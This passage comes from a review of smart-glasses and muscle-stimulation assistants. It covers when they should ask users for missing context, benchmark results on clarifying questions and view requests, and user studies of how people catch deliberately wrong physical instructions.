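| "Twist the cap. If it spins freely, press down as you twist" | 2 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.05 × 30 = 4.25 |
| "Is there any writing on the lid?" | 8 |

Asking is the worst choice here, even though the plain instruction is wrong for 20 per cent of bottles. Asking would beat the plain instruction only if that error rate were above 27 per cent (8 / 30).

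Now suppose the wearer asks how to change the blade of a mitre saw, and the assistant can't see the plug but is 98 per cent sure that the saw is unplugged. Telling someone to handle the blade of a live saw is usually harmless but occasionally disastrous, so we can count it as an average loss of 100,000 seconds, a little over a day.

| What the assistant says | Expected cost in seconds |
|---|---|
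| "Loosen the bolt that holds the blade" | 0.02 × 100,000 = 2,000 |
| "Is the saw unplugged?" | 8 + 0.02 × 0.05 × 100,000 = 108 |
| "Pull out the plug and put it where you can see it" | 10 |

The expected loss from asking is more than 8 seconds because the wearer is sometimes mistaken. In this example, she is assumed to say yes in one of every 20 cases where the saw is still plugged in. Even so, asking is far better than assuming. The last instruction is better still, because it is safe whether or not the saw is plugged in and doesn't depend on anyone's memory. An assistant should look for an instruction like this before it interrupts with a question, just as it should tell someone to switch off the power and test a wire instead of asking about its colour.

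### Where the rule goes wrong

The calculation needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that claims a model gives a probability of 80 per cent are true about 80 per cent of the time. Suppose a model gives twist caps a probability of 95 per cent, but only 60 per cent of the bottles people ask about have them. The model would calculate an expected loss from guessing of 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 seconds, so it wouldn't ask. The real expected loss is 0.40 × 30 = 12 seconds, so an 8-second question would have been worth asking.

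For the saw, the rule requires the assistant to ask whenever the chance of error is above 8 / 100,000, or 0.008 per cent. Nobody should trust a model's probabilities to that precision, so better calibration alone can't solve the problem. Dangerous steps need a fixed safety instruction that the assistant gives however confident it is.

The rule also fails if the right case isn't on the model's list. Suppose the saw is cordless. The assistant asks "Is it unplugged?", the wearer truthfully says yes, and the assistant becomes almost certain that the blade can't move, although the battery is still in. Asking "How does this saw get its power?" would have been safer, because an open question can bring up a case that isn't on the list.

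*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives some evidence that poor calibration is an obstacle. It tested three leading vision-language models on 2,079 questions, some of which it had made unanswerable. The models rarely declined to answer under ordinary prompts, and even simple rules based on confidence did better. When evidence was damaged or contradictory, the models tried to reconcile it instead of declining. The paper concludes that poor calibration limits the models more than a lack of reasoning steps does.

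### How often models ask without help

*EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) is the newest test of whether models ask for missing context. The model receives a first-person video and a request to carry out on a simulated version of Amazon, YouTube or Google Maps. In 28 of the tasks, the request could refer to more than one thing in the video. Asking a question takes one of the model's 20 steps, and the first question always gets an answer that resolves the ambiguity.

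Six models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, attempted each of these tasks twice, once given the whole video in advance and once with the video arriving during the task. They asked in only seven of the 336 runs, and six of those seven succeeded.

The models' success rates don't show this. When the video arrived during the task, GPT-6.1 Terra completed 23 of the 28 tasks but asked only once. The researchers reviewed 78 successful runs by four of the models and found that in 69 of them, the model chose while the request was still ambiguous, so most of these successes were correct guesses. When the request specified the object in words, GPT-6.1 Terra completed all 28 tasks.

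The models can ask for missing context. In longer tasks that combined several kinds of change, Gemini 3.8 Flash obtained an answer in 26 of the 68 tasks that offered one, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so in nine. A model might be more careful with physical instructions, because a wrong turn of a valve is harder to undo than a wrong item in a shopping basket. Nobody seems to have tested that on models this recent.

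### Asking for a better view

*ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on pictures that don't contain enough information, such as one of an object hidden behind toy blocks. The model can name the object, say it doesn't know, or choose a suggestion such as moving the blocks. If the suggestion is useful, the model gets a new picture and tries again.

The models were right 79.8 per cent of the time on average when they had a clear picture from the start, but only about 17.5 per cent when they had to obtain it themselves. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 identified none of the objects behind the blocks and almost never asked anyone to move the blocks.

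The average rose to only 25.8 per cent with an added hint that moving something might help. In 16.0 per cent of cases, the models kept requesting changes until they ran out of attempts, even if the object had come into view. An assistant that did this would keep telling the wearer to move the camera and never say how to open the bottle.

Some models that made more requests were no better at detecting when one was needed. When De Min and colleagues replaced the useful suggestions with irrelevant ones, such as rewinding the video when the picture was a sketch, LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B chose a suggestion 49 per cent of the time, up from 37. It seems to have chosen suggestions as an alternative to "I don't know" rather than for the evidence they could provide.

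To ask for a useful new view, a model must notice that its current view is unreliable and work out which other view would help. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these two abilities in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, using computer-generated rooms where they could gradually block an object or move the camera so that the smaller of two objects looked larger. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The stronger models could often pick the most useful of five views when asked to, but they did much worse when they first had to notice that the current view was unreliable. As an object disappeared from sight, the models became only slightly and inconsistently more likely to decline to answer.

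A better view also helped more than adding depth measurements to the misleading view. For a wearable assistant, this is a reason to try asking the wearer to move her head before adding another sensor to the glasses.

However, an assistant that notices a bad picture may still be unable to tell the user how to fix it. In *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), a study of visually impaired people using Be My AI, the assistant sometimes recognised what the user wanted to photograph and what was wrong with the picture, but couldn't say how to adjust the camera. *LIME* (2026) works on this problem by training a model on pairs of first-person frames to predict, from the current view and a stated intention, how the camera should move to show something more useful.

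### Training models to ask, and the risk of too many questions

De Min and colleagues also trained two small models to make requests. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, r for a valid request and 0 for anything else, with r set to 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If the model's chance of answering correctly is p, answering earns p on average and a valid request earns r, so the model should ask when p is below r. This is the simple form of the rule above, with r in place of 1 − k / L.

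The results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B fit this. Before training, it averaged 11.0 per cent with 0.4 requests per question. With r at 0.5 it reached 37.4 per cent with 0.9 requests, and with r at 0.75 it reached 38.6 per cent with 1.2. When r was 1, the reward for a request was always at least as high as the reward for an answer, and the model made 15.1 requests per question and rarely answered correctly. The training used only sketches and cropped photographs, but the model also improved on the other five kinds of picture.

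No single value of r suits every task, though. With the invented numbers above, r should be about 0.73 for the bottle cap and above 0.9999 for the saw. A model trained at the lower value would take far too many risks with the saw, and one trained at the higher value would ask far too many questions about the bottle cap. The developer has to make the threshold depend on how serious a mistake would be.

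Declining to answer without looking further can also mean withholding many true statements. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) tested a system on 1,440 statements about whether an object was in a picture, half of them true. When at most 5 per cent of the statements it made could be false, the system could make only 18 per cent of the 1,440, so it held back about two thirds of the true ones. Gathering more evidence raised the share of pairs in which it ranked the true statement above the false one from 83.8 to 87.9 per cent. The examples in the paper use LLaVA-1.5, an old model, so a current one would probably hold back less.

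The earlier training experiment by Ahmed and colleagues had a similar drawback, because the model also refused to answer more questions about good images. *Dr. No* (2026) instead adjusts signals inside a model while it runs. By default, LLaVA 1.6 rarely declined to answer. The adjustment made it decline more often when it should, but the gains varied with why a question had no answer.

When a model does need to ask a question, one answer is often enough. In *AQuA* (2026), small models based on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3-2B and trained to handle ambiguity answered 80 and 73 per cent of highly ambiguous cases correctly, respectively, after a single clarifying hint. GPT-5 wrote those hints, and a real wearer's reply may be less helpful. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* (2025) found smaller gains of just under 6 points on ambiguous questions after training LLaVA models with 7 and 13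 billion parameters to ask clarifying questions.

### The Plug-and-Play Clarifier

A developer who can't retrain a model can put the checks in separate software around it. *Plug-and-Play Clarifier* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for smart glasses, with one module for each of three problems.

When a request is worded unclearly, a language model lists the known and missing details and assigns each missing detail a priority. It generates a question about the most important one, adds the user's reply to the conversation and makes the list again. Once nothing important is missing, it stops and summarizes what the user wants.

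For poor images, a vision-language model extracts the object's name, such as "menu", from the user's request, and a separate detector looks for that object in the picture. If the detector can't find it, the system tells the user to point the camera at it. If the detector finds it, the system uses fixed rules to check whether the object is too large, too small, cut off by the edge of the picture or blurred. It then gives a matching instruction, such as "Move further away" or "Hold steady", and checks the next picture.

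When it is unclear what someone is pointing at, software outlines the hand and estimates the distance to every point in the picture. It extends a 3D line from the base of the finger through the fingertip until the line meets a surface. It then crops the picture to include both that spot and the hand, and sends the crop to the vision-language model with the question.

Yang and colleagues tested the wording module on published sets of vague requests. For the other two, they took 1,000 pictures with smart glasses, half with visual flaws and half with someone pointing. These are some of the results:

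| What the test measures | Model | Alone | With the clarifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a request is vague | Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4% | 53.0% |
| Judging whether a request is vague | Llama-3.1-405B | 54.9% | 60.1% |
| Giving the exact camera correction | GPT-4o | 40.6% | 61.4% |
| Giving the exact camera correction | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.2% | 64.6% |
| Answering about the object pointed at | GPT-4o | 65.2% | 69.0% |
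| Answering about the object pointed at | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 72.6% |

The improvement for Qwen2.5-7B is probably smaller than it looks. Guessing at random between "vague" and "clear" would be right half the time, so a score of 24.4 per cent suggests that many replies were in the wrong format. Yang and colleagues saw another small model fail in the same way when it had to do everything in one prompt.

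The gains in camera corrections are more convincing, because once a detector has found an object, working out whether it is too far left is simple geometry. All the models tested are well behind today's, but a fixed rule should still do this check reliably and with little computation. The pointing module gained less, and it fails mainly on thin or reflective surfaces, where the distance estimate is poor and the line passes through the object. Glass bottles and chrome taps may well cause this problem.

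The image checks also test for general flaws rather than for the detail the instruction depends on. A sharp, centred picture of a bottle with fingers over the lid could pass all of them. The tight crop of the spray can could pass too, because nothing prompts the system to check for a pan. The published results also don't include how often the clarifier asks users to retake a picture that was already good enough.

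The clarifier's questions can make conversations much longer. On one set of vague requests, it raised the share of missing details that GPT-4 recovered from 75.4 to 80.5 per cent, but the average conversation grew from 1.85 to 3.71 rounds. Mistral-7B-v0.3 went from recovering none of the missing details to recovering 74.8 per cent, but this took an average of 12 rounds of questions, which few people trying to open a stuck cap would answer.

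### Choosing between answering and asking in Egocentric Co-Pilot

Many of the same researchers built the clarifier into *Egocentric Co-Pilot*, their smart-glasses assistant. When the assistant's language model detects high uncertainty or conflicting readings of a request, the clarifier lists a few possible interpretations, plus the option to ask the user. It scores each option by weighing how informative it is against the burden of the interaction, then picks the one with the highest score. If asking scores highest, the assistant asks a brief question, such as whether the user means the piece on the left or the one near the corner, and adds the reply to its input before acting.

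This is close to the rule above, but the paper doesn't give the formula for the score or the costs in it. The choice also comes up only after the language model has detected its own uncertainty, so a model that assigns high confidence to a twist cap would never reach the step where it could ask.

In one published example, a user asked about the weather and Egocentric Co-Pilot asked where the user was. Three commercial devices gave the weather for the wrong place, two of them for Beijing. Four others, including Ray-Ban Meta and Apple Vision Pro, gave the right location without asking. Asking was better than guessing wrong, but reading the location from a sensor would have been better still.

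Four people rated recordings of Egocentric Co-Pilot, several commercial devices and a human helper without knowing which was which. Egocentric Co-Pilot averaged about 4.7 out of 5 and the human about 4.9. The ratings cover the whole assistant, and the researchers didn't test it without the clarifier, so it's unclear how much the clarifier's questions contributed.

### Adding hand positions to the picture

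An assistant can sometimes get more information from the image it already has, without involving the wearer. *EgoHandICL* (Xie, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the wearer's hands in three dimensions from a first-person image. An existing program first makes a rough estimate. The system then finds a similar image for which it has both a rough estimate and the measured hand position, and uses the difference between them to guide its correction of the new estimate.

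On laboratory recordings, the average error at each joint was 4.0 millimetres, compared with 5.5 for the best earlier system. These figures exclude errors in the hand's overall position and orientation, because the scoring first lines up the reconstructed hand with the real one. On more varied recordings and without this alignment, the error was 21.1 millimetres, compared with 25.5. The unaligned error is more relevant to reaching for a handle, which depends on which way the palm faces.

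Xie and colleagues then gave the reconstructions to vision-language models as extra visual prompts and tested how well the models identified what the hands were doing:

| Model | Whole action correct, without hand positions | With hand positions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 58% | 61% |
| EgoGPT | 46% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64% | 69% |

In one example, the video shows someone working with a bowl of rice. The model described the right hand as stirring with a utensil when it didn't have the reconstruction, but with it described both hands working together and the fingers pressing the rice into shape. People usually stir rice in a bowl, so the reconstruction seems to have corrected a default assumption.

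The reconstruction comes from the same camera, so it mainly helps when the model would otherwise misread a visible hand. If an object hides some of the fingers, the system infers their position from similar pictures, which is also a kind of default assumption. The assistant should therefore mark hidden fingers as estimated before passing their positions to the model. Retrieving the similar pictures is currently too slow for live use because it relies on a 72-billion-parameter model.

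### Delay, interruption, battery and privacy

The value of extra context has to be weighed against several drawbacks. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026), a survey, lists distraction, badly timed interruptions and exposure of private information among the things an assistant has to avoid while it deals with uncertainty.

Most of the delay comes from the language model. On a desktop graphics card, Yang and colleagues' image check took about 0.2 seconds and the geometry for pointing took less than 0.4, but the model call that followed took 5.7. Checking every picture for blur therefore adds little delay, while having a model check every request for ambiguity adds much more. Asking a question also adds the time it takes to speak, listen and run the model again.

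Interruptions are more disruptive when the wearer's hands are busy or other people are listening. Participants in the earlier *SpeechLess* study avoided talking to their glasses in libraries and offices, so even a short question could be unwelcome to them. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), a diary study with blind and low-vision people, recommends finding out the user's goal and restating it for confirmation. If the assistant guesses the goal well, the user can answer "You want the cap off?" with a nod or a single word.

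Continuous sensing drains the battery quickly. The glasses that ran Egocentric Co-Pilot lasted about 20 minutes while streaming video with the display on, and they slowed down as the charge fell. If an assistant keeps the camera running in case it later needs a frame that shows the lid, the battery may run out before the recipe is finished. Taking a picture only when the wearer asks for help uses far less power but leaves no record of earlier steps.

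Sharing location and body data also puts privacy at risk, and that risk is hard to measure in seconds. A record of someone's movements can reveal a tremor or an injury, and a precise location can reveal a home address. Egocentric Co-Pilot sends its video to remote servers, and the prototype did not yet have end-to-end encryption or immediate deletion.

Software on the device can reduce the exposure by sending only what the instruction depends on. For the tilt-turn window, it could send "Germany" without the street. For the golf club, it could send "left hand free" instead of a full record of the body. Egocentric Co-Pilot proposes something similar for video, where the glasses would process or mask faces and text before sending anything. Masking all text would create a new gap in context, however, because it would also remove the words "push down" from the lid.

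## Checks on the instruction: joint limits, new photographs and the user

An assistant can catch some wrong instructions before they do harm, even if it has neither obtained the missing context nor asked for it. Ho and colleagues' muscle-stimulation system does this with fixed rules about the body, a monitor that follows the moving limb, and a new photograph after each movement. The wearer can also object at any time.

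### Passing the rest of a turn up the arm

The rules use a table of joint limits, the tracked pose and a list of connected joints. They block commands that no body could follow, such as turning the neck 180 degrees. They also block commands that the wearer can't follow from her current position, such as turning her neck another 10 degrees when it is already at its limit.

In an arm or a leg, the rules first try to rescue the command by passing whatever the joint can't manage to the next joint towards the torso. Let θ be the angle that the command asks for, r₁ the movement left in the named joint before it reaches its limit, and r₂ the movement left in the next joint. The two joints then move by

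m₁ = min(θ, r₁)

m₂ = min(θ − m₁, r₂)

and so on up the limb. If some of the angle is left over after the last joint, the rules stop the command.

In the published case, the command is for 45 degrees at the wrist, but the wrist moves by 14 degrees and the elbow by the remaining 31. If the wrist were already at its limit, the elbow would have to move by all 45.

Adding up the angles keeps the hand pointing in the intended direction only if the joints turn about parallel axes. With the thumb up, bending the hand towards the thumb and bending the elbow both lift the hand, so the angles add up. With the palm down, the same wrist movement swings the hand sideways while the elbow still lifts it. Bending the elbow also changes the hand's position. With a 25-centimetre forearm, a 31-degree turn at the elbow shifts the wrist by about 13 centimetres, which is enough to take a hand off a bottle cap.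 The wearer has to correct for this herself.

### The half-turn of a window handle

In the ablation study by Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.1 correctly worked out that opening a tilt-turn window for ventilation takes a 180-degree turn of the handle, but it assigned the whole turn to the wrist, which can't turn that far.

The plain model and the version of the system without body knowledge both passed this command on unchanged. The other versions added shoulder and elbow movements to complete the turn. Even the version without pose data did this, presumably because a wrist cannot turn 180 degrees, whatever its starting position.

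If the system had mistaken the window for an ordinary casement, as it did when it had no location, it would have told the wearer to turn the handle sideways, a quarter-turn. Most wrists can manage that from a thumb-up position, so the rules would probably pass the wrong instruction unchanged, even though they have to rework the right one.

As the pill bottle example showed, the rules test only whether the body can make a movement, not whether the movement suits the mechanism. Shaking a can of cooking oil and moving the left hand instead of the right are also well within the joint limits.

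### Monitoring the limb as it moves

While the current is on, another set of rules compares the movement of the joint with the direction the command called for:

| What the joint does | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Moves in the expected direction | Continues |
| Hardly moves for 3 seconds | Turns off the current, then skips the movement or ends the sequence, depending on the wearer's settings |
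| Moves in the opposite direction | Ends the interaction |

The last rule lets the wearer stop the system by pulling against it. A collision can also trigger this stop, for example if the arm hits a shelf and bounces back. The wearer can also say "EMS stop". The software that listens for this command runs separately, so a slow reply from the language model doesn't block it.

Movement is an imperfect sign of success, though. Pushing down on a child-lock cap takes force but hardly moves the hand, so the monitor may treat a correct push as a failure. If the wearer has chosen to skip failed movements, the system would then turn the cap without the push. The monitor also passes a wrong movement that meets no resistance, such as shaking the wrong hand.

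To stop the device by resisting, the wearer must also be able to overpower it. *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies* (2026) describes devices that act on the body in ways ranging from gentle prompts to strong interventions that can make resistance difficult or impossible in the moment. Ho and colleagues calibrate the current for each person so that it doesn't hurt, and offer two weaker settings. "Nudge" uses a medium current, and "tactile" produces a sensation on the skin without moving the limb. Both let the wearer feel what the system plans to do before it acts at full strength.

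The spoken summary is another chance to catch a mistake, but how useful it is depends on what it includes. The system told the cyclist "I am going to move your right foot", which would reveal that it had chosen the wrong foot. For the window, it said "I will move fingers and arm", which would fit the casement plan just as well as the correct one.

### What a new photograph can correct

At each checkpoint, GPT-4.1 uses the new photograph to choose the next movement from the list it has already generated. It can skip a movement if the wearer has done two steps at once, or repeat one up to five times.

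A checkpoint that only chooses from an existing list cannot supply an action that the list omits. If the list for a bottle cap contains only squeezing and turning, the system cannot choose pushing, whatever a new photograph shows. It has to generate a new plan, which it did for the traveller's pill bottle only after she intervened.

The table below shows which errors the automatic checks would probably catch, judging from how they work. Ho and colleagues didn't test this.

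| Error | Joint-limit rules | Movement monitor | New photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the wrist by 180 degrees | Yes | Yes, if the wrist stops moving | Yes, if the handle is in view |
| Turning a push-and-turn cap without pushing | No | No, if the cap spins freely | Shows that the cap is still on |
| Shaking the empty hand | No | No | Only if both hands are in view |
| Leaving out the shake before painting | No | No | Probably not |
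| Using a casement's quarter-turn on a tilt-turn window | No | No | Shows the handle in the wrong position |

When the photograph shows a problem, GPT-4.1 still has to detect it. The ablation study used only starting photographs and the user study used stored sequences of movements, so neither measured how often GPT-4.1 does so.

### Recognising a finished step

*RegulAR* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of a different assistant, gives some idea of how reliable checkpoints might be. The assistant runs on an augmented-reality headset, guiding people through a task and warning them about mistakes. Before the task, GPT-5 turns the written instructions into a graph showing which steps must come before others. During the task, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small and now old model, examines recent camera frames every five seconds. The software then uses the graph to accept or reject the model's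 assessment.

Twelve people made microwave scrambled eggs and scented candles, one with this system and the other with a version that had the same model but no graph. The first and third rows below are published results, and the others follow from the published counts:

| | Without the graph | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Finished steps that the model recognised | 46% | 90% |
| "Finished" verdicts that were right | 92% | 82% |
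| Skipped steps that the model recognised | 67% | 76% |
| Warnings about skipped steps that were right | 21% | 76% |

These figures cover only the moments when the model had correctly identified what the person was doing. It did so 69 per cent of the time without the graph and 90 per cent with it, so the real performance of both versions was lower, especially without the graph.

Without the graph, the model missed more than half of the finished steps but was usually right when it labeled a step finished. In a muscle-stimulation system, missing a finished step would make the system repeat a movement, such as turning a cap that is already off. Wrongly labeling a step finished would make it move on too early. Which error is worse depends on the task, since repeating a turn is usually harmless, unlike repeating a cut with a saw.

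The graph checks the order of steps in roughly the way the joint-limit rules check angles. It could catch a plan that releases nails from a magnetic sweeper before picking them up. But the graph comes from the instructions, so any mistakes in them carry over. If the instructions are for an ordinary screw cap but the wearer's cap needs a push, the graph won't include one, and the software might even flag the wearer's correct push as unnecessary.

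### The cost of another attempt

A single call to GPT-4.1 takes 7.2 seconds on average. The muscle-stimulation system makes three calls per plan and takes an average of 23.6 seconds, with a standard deviation of 6.3 seconds. If these times follow a bell curve, about one plan in six takes longer than 30 seconds.

The delay makes every correction slow. A wearer who rejects the first plan and asks for another has waited about 47 seconds by the time the second is ready, not counting the time for the movements or for the model calls at each checkpoint. Ho and colleagues chose examples where a delay does no harm and used stored replies in their demonstration video. A current model might well be faster, but the chain would still need three calls.

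Guidance can also arrive too late even when the system checks often. In the study by Ye and colleagues, half the participants mentioned delays with the graph-based system, and some of its warnings came after the relevant moment.

### Five kinds of planted error

The last check is the person. Ho and colleagues tested it with 12 participants, who each did six tasks, making 72 trials. For the tilt-turn window, the system gave correct instructions from the start. For the other five tasks, it began with a deliberate error:

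| Task | Kind of error | What the stimulation did |
|---|---|---|
| Open a child-lock pill bottle | Misunderstood mechanism | Turned the cap without pushing it |
| Move nails with a magnetic sweeper | Wrong order | Pulled the release lever before picking up the nails |
| Take two pictures with a disposable camera | Nonsensical movement | Added unrelated elbow movements |
| Remove an avocado's stone | Wrong joint | Turned the neck instead of the hand |
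| Paint with a spray can | Wrong hand | Shook the left hand while the right held the can |

The participants wore smart glasses and electrodes, 26 in all, and said what they were thinking as they worked. They could ask the system to repeat a movement, slow down or "think again". The researchers turned off the spoken summary so that people had only the movements to guide them.

Participants succeeded in 66 of the 72 trials, or 92 per cent. All 12 opened the window. In the five tasks that began with an error, they succeeded in 54 of 60 trials, or 90 per cent. One participant couldn't open the pill bottle even after feeling the correct movements. The other five failures were all in the spray-can task.

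### How people recovered

Some people worked out the task from the faulty movements alone. When the sweeper picked up no nails, one participant added a release movement of her own to find out how it worked. In the camera task, one person ignored the stray movements and understood that he had to turn the dial and press the shutter. Another thought the elbow movements, which the researchers had meant to be meaningless, were for looking through the viewfinder.

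Others asked the system to think again. Seven participants did this after trying movements that didn't work, as with a pill bottle that stayed closed. Eight did it as soon as a movement seemed illogical, and some did both on different tasks. On average, each participant also asked for a full repeat about 15 times and a repeat of one step about seven times.

All 12 participants understood that the stimulation showed a gesture and not an exact position, so they aimed their hands themselves. Three also used more force than the stimulation did. These adjustments help explain why rough instructions can be useful, and mean that the success rates measure the person and the system together.

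One participant thought that people notice errors immediately by bodily intuition, whereas they have to read written instructions and perhaps check them. That is plausible when, for example, the neck turns instead of the hand. But the study had no group with spoken or written instructions, so it can't show that people detect errors better through their muscles than from instructions.

### The 28 and 65 per cent figures

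Ho and colleagues report that participants recovered without asking again in 28 per cent of cases and by asking again in 65 per cent. These add up to 93 per cent, although only 90 per cent of the trials succeeded. The paper refers to the 28 per cent once as a share of the successes and once as a share of the trials, so it helps to try the possible denominators:

| 28% is a share of | 65% is a share of | Recoveries without and with asking again | Total |
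|---|---|---|---|
| 60 trials | 60 trials | 17 + 39 | 56, more than the 54 successes |
| 54 successes | 54 successes | 15 + 35 | 50, with four successes unexplained |
| 54 successes | 60 trials | 15 + 39 | 54, an exact match |

The last reading is very likely right. People recovered by themselves in 25 per cent of all 60 trials, recovered after asking again in 65 per cent and failed in 10 per cent.

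People recovered from the faulty instructions in two ways. In the 15 trials without a second request, they managed with the instructions they had. In the other 39, they recognised that something was wrong, or at least wanted another answer, so they asked again and received correct instructions that the researchers had stored in advance.

### When the second answer is also wrong

A real system that still lacks the decisive context has no stored correct answer. Let q be the chance that its second answer is right. If everyone who asked again needed that answer and asked only once, the expected success rate in the five tasks would be

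(15 + 39q) / 60

This gives 90 per cent when q is 1, as in the study, but 58 per cent when q is 0.5 and 25 per cent when q is 0. The last figure is probably too low, because some people would have found the solution after a few more minutes with the object.

The value of q depends on what information the second request adds. In the earlier invented example, 15 per cent of caps need a push and a twist, and 5 per cent need a squeeze and a twist. If the system learns that twisting alone has failed and rules it out, the chance of a push-and-twist cap rises from 15 to 75 per cent (15 / 20). If the prompt doesn't mention the failure, twisting alone remains the best guess, and a model that picks the most likely answer will repeat it.

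The system built by Ho and colleagues adds the output of the previous attempt to the new prompt, which should help. But a user who says only "think again" doesn't tell the model what went wrong. If the model shook the wrong hand because its input didn't show which one held the can, a second request without a new photograph or pose will lack the same information. The user could supply it by saying "The can is in my right hand."

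*Lost in Instructions* shows that repeated requests to live AI tools can fail. Seven blind people tried to assemble a desk organiser and a ring light, and to set up and repair a lamp timer and an alarm clock. They used their usual tools, including Be My AI, Seeing AI and, for two of them, ChatGPT. Only one of the 28 attempts succeeded within the time limit and without human help.

In that study, 64 per cent of the AI responses contained confident false information, such as a lock or a slider that didn't exist. Participants spent 20 to 30 per cent of their time asking again for directions they could follow without sight, but this seldom improved the guidance. When an experimenter described the parts by touch and gave one action at a time, participants made nearly 80 per cent fewer requests for clarification than with the AI tools.

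Stored answers explain only part of the difference between the two studies. The participants in *Lost in Instructions* also couldn't check a wrong description by looking, and their products were more complicated than a bottle. The one success came from a former carpenter, who also did best on the desk organiser but got no steps right on the timer or the clock. His experience made up for poor instructions only where he already knew that kind of work. People who need an assistant often lack such knowledge. In interviews before the test, a participant who had searched for a non-existent button said, "you start doubting yourself instead of the instructions".

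### Errors with no visible result

The five spray-can failures show the risk of relying on people to notice errors. These participants painted without ever reporting that the can needed shaking, and the effect of not shaking it may not be visible in the paint at first. Counting this as a failure is perhaps a little strict, because someone may understand a step without mentioning it.

One of the five participants noticed that the left-hand movements made no sense and asked the system to think again, which should have triggered the correct movements. That participant still never reported the need to shake the can, so a user who feels a movement may not understand its purpose.

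Each kind of error appeared in only one task, so the study can't separate the effect of a wrong hand from the effect of a task whose result hides the mistake. Shaking the wrong hand might have caused less trouble if the object didn't work at all until it was shaken.

The participants were also well placed to catch errors. They were 25 years old on average, all right-handed, and knew the goal of each task. Five of the six tasks started with bad instructions, so they soon had reason to be suspicious. Someone whose assistant has been right for the past month might check its instructions much less carefully. The participants also handled nothing very dangerous. With a mitre saw, it would be very unsafe to check for an error by letting the system finish a movement.

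The study also didn't include people who did the tasks without help. Some participants would surely have opened the window or the bottle by themselves, so the 92 per cent success rate doesn't measure how much the stimulation helped.

### Following wrong guidance in other studies

Bellos, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, did include such a comparison. Twelve people made tea, pinwheel sandwiches and a dessert quesadilla, and applied a tourniquet. They did each task with an augmented-reality assistant, with paper instructions and with only a short description of the goal. These are the results for people doing a task for the first time:

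| Help | Task success | Steps with an error | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 20% | 39% | 106 seconds |
| Paper instructions | 29% | 18% | 144 seconds |
| AI assistant | 70% | 16% | 187 seconds |

The assistant greatly improved task success, although people made errors in almost as many steps as they did with paper. Participants rated the relevance of its answers only 2.7 out of 5. Its language models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo, are long out of date.

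These results provide little evidence about missing context, however. The assistant took its steps from a library prepared for the four tasks, and the language model mainly put them into conversational wording, so it didn't have to guess what kind of tourniquet or tortilla was involved. Bellos and colleagues gave no deliberately wrong guidance, and their figures don't separate the errors the assistant caused from those people made on their own.

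In the study by Ye and colleagues, the assistant gave wrong guidance by accident. The version without the graph kept telling one participant to add milk that was already in the eggs, and the participant eventually made the mixture too thin. Another lost trust in the voice guidance and relied on the written instructions instead. Participants also left decisions to the assistant, especially when the task was unfamiliar or they were unsure, which is when people are least able to recognise a wrong default assumption.

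The milk example also shows that an error can grow through repetition. Adding milk once was correct, so each new suggestion to add it looked reasonable by itself. To reject the repeated suggestions, the participant would have had to trust their own memory over the assistant's apparent knowledge of the task.

The way guidance appears may encourage this. *From Following to Understanding* (2025) found that participants had high trust in augmented-reality instructions and described them as part of the physical task. It suggests that a simple display with no visible source may lead people to accept instructions uncritically and overlook hazards. This evidence comes from interviews, so it raises a concern but doesn't show how often accidents happen. Muscle stimulation is even more directly part of the task, but the strangeness of having an arm moved might keep people alert. Nobody has compared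 the two kinds of guidance.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) measures reliance on wrong suggestions more precisely, but in desk work. People who answered questions with the help of a model's suggestions adopted them 77 per cent of the time when the model was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong. The model had low confidence on these questions, so they were probably hard for people to check too. Reliance on wrong physical instructions may be lower when the result is visible, because it is easier to see that a bottle is still closed than that an answer is false.

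Whether people correct a mistake also depends on how much effort it takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. With live muscle stimulation, correcting a wrong plan means noticing the mistake, stopping the movement, asking again and waiting about 24 seconds. The user study used stored replies, which removed almost all of that wait, so asking again was easier for its participants than it would be for real wearers.
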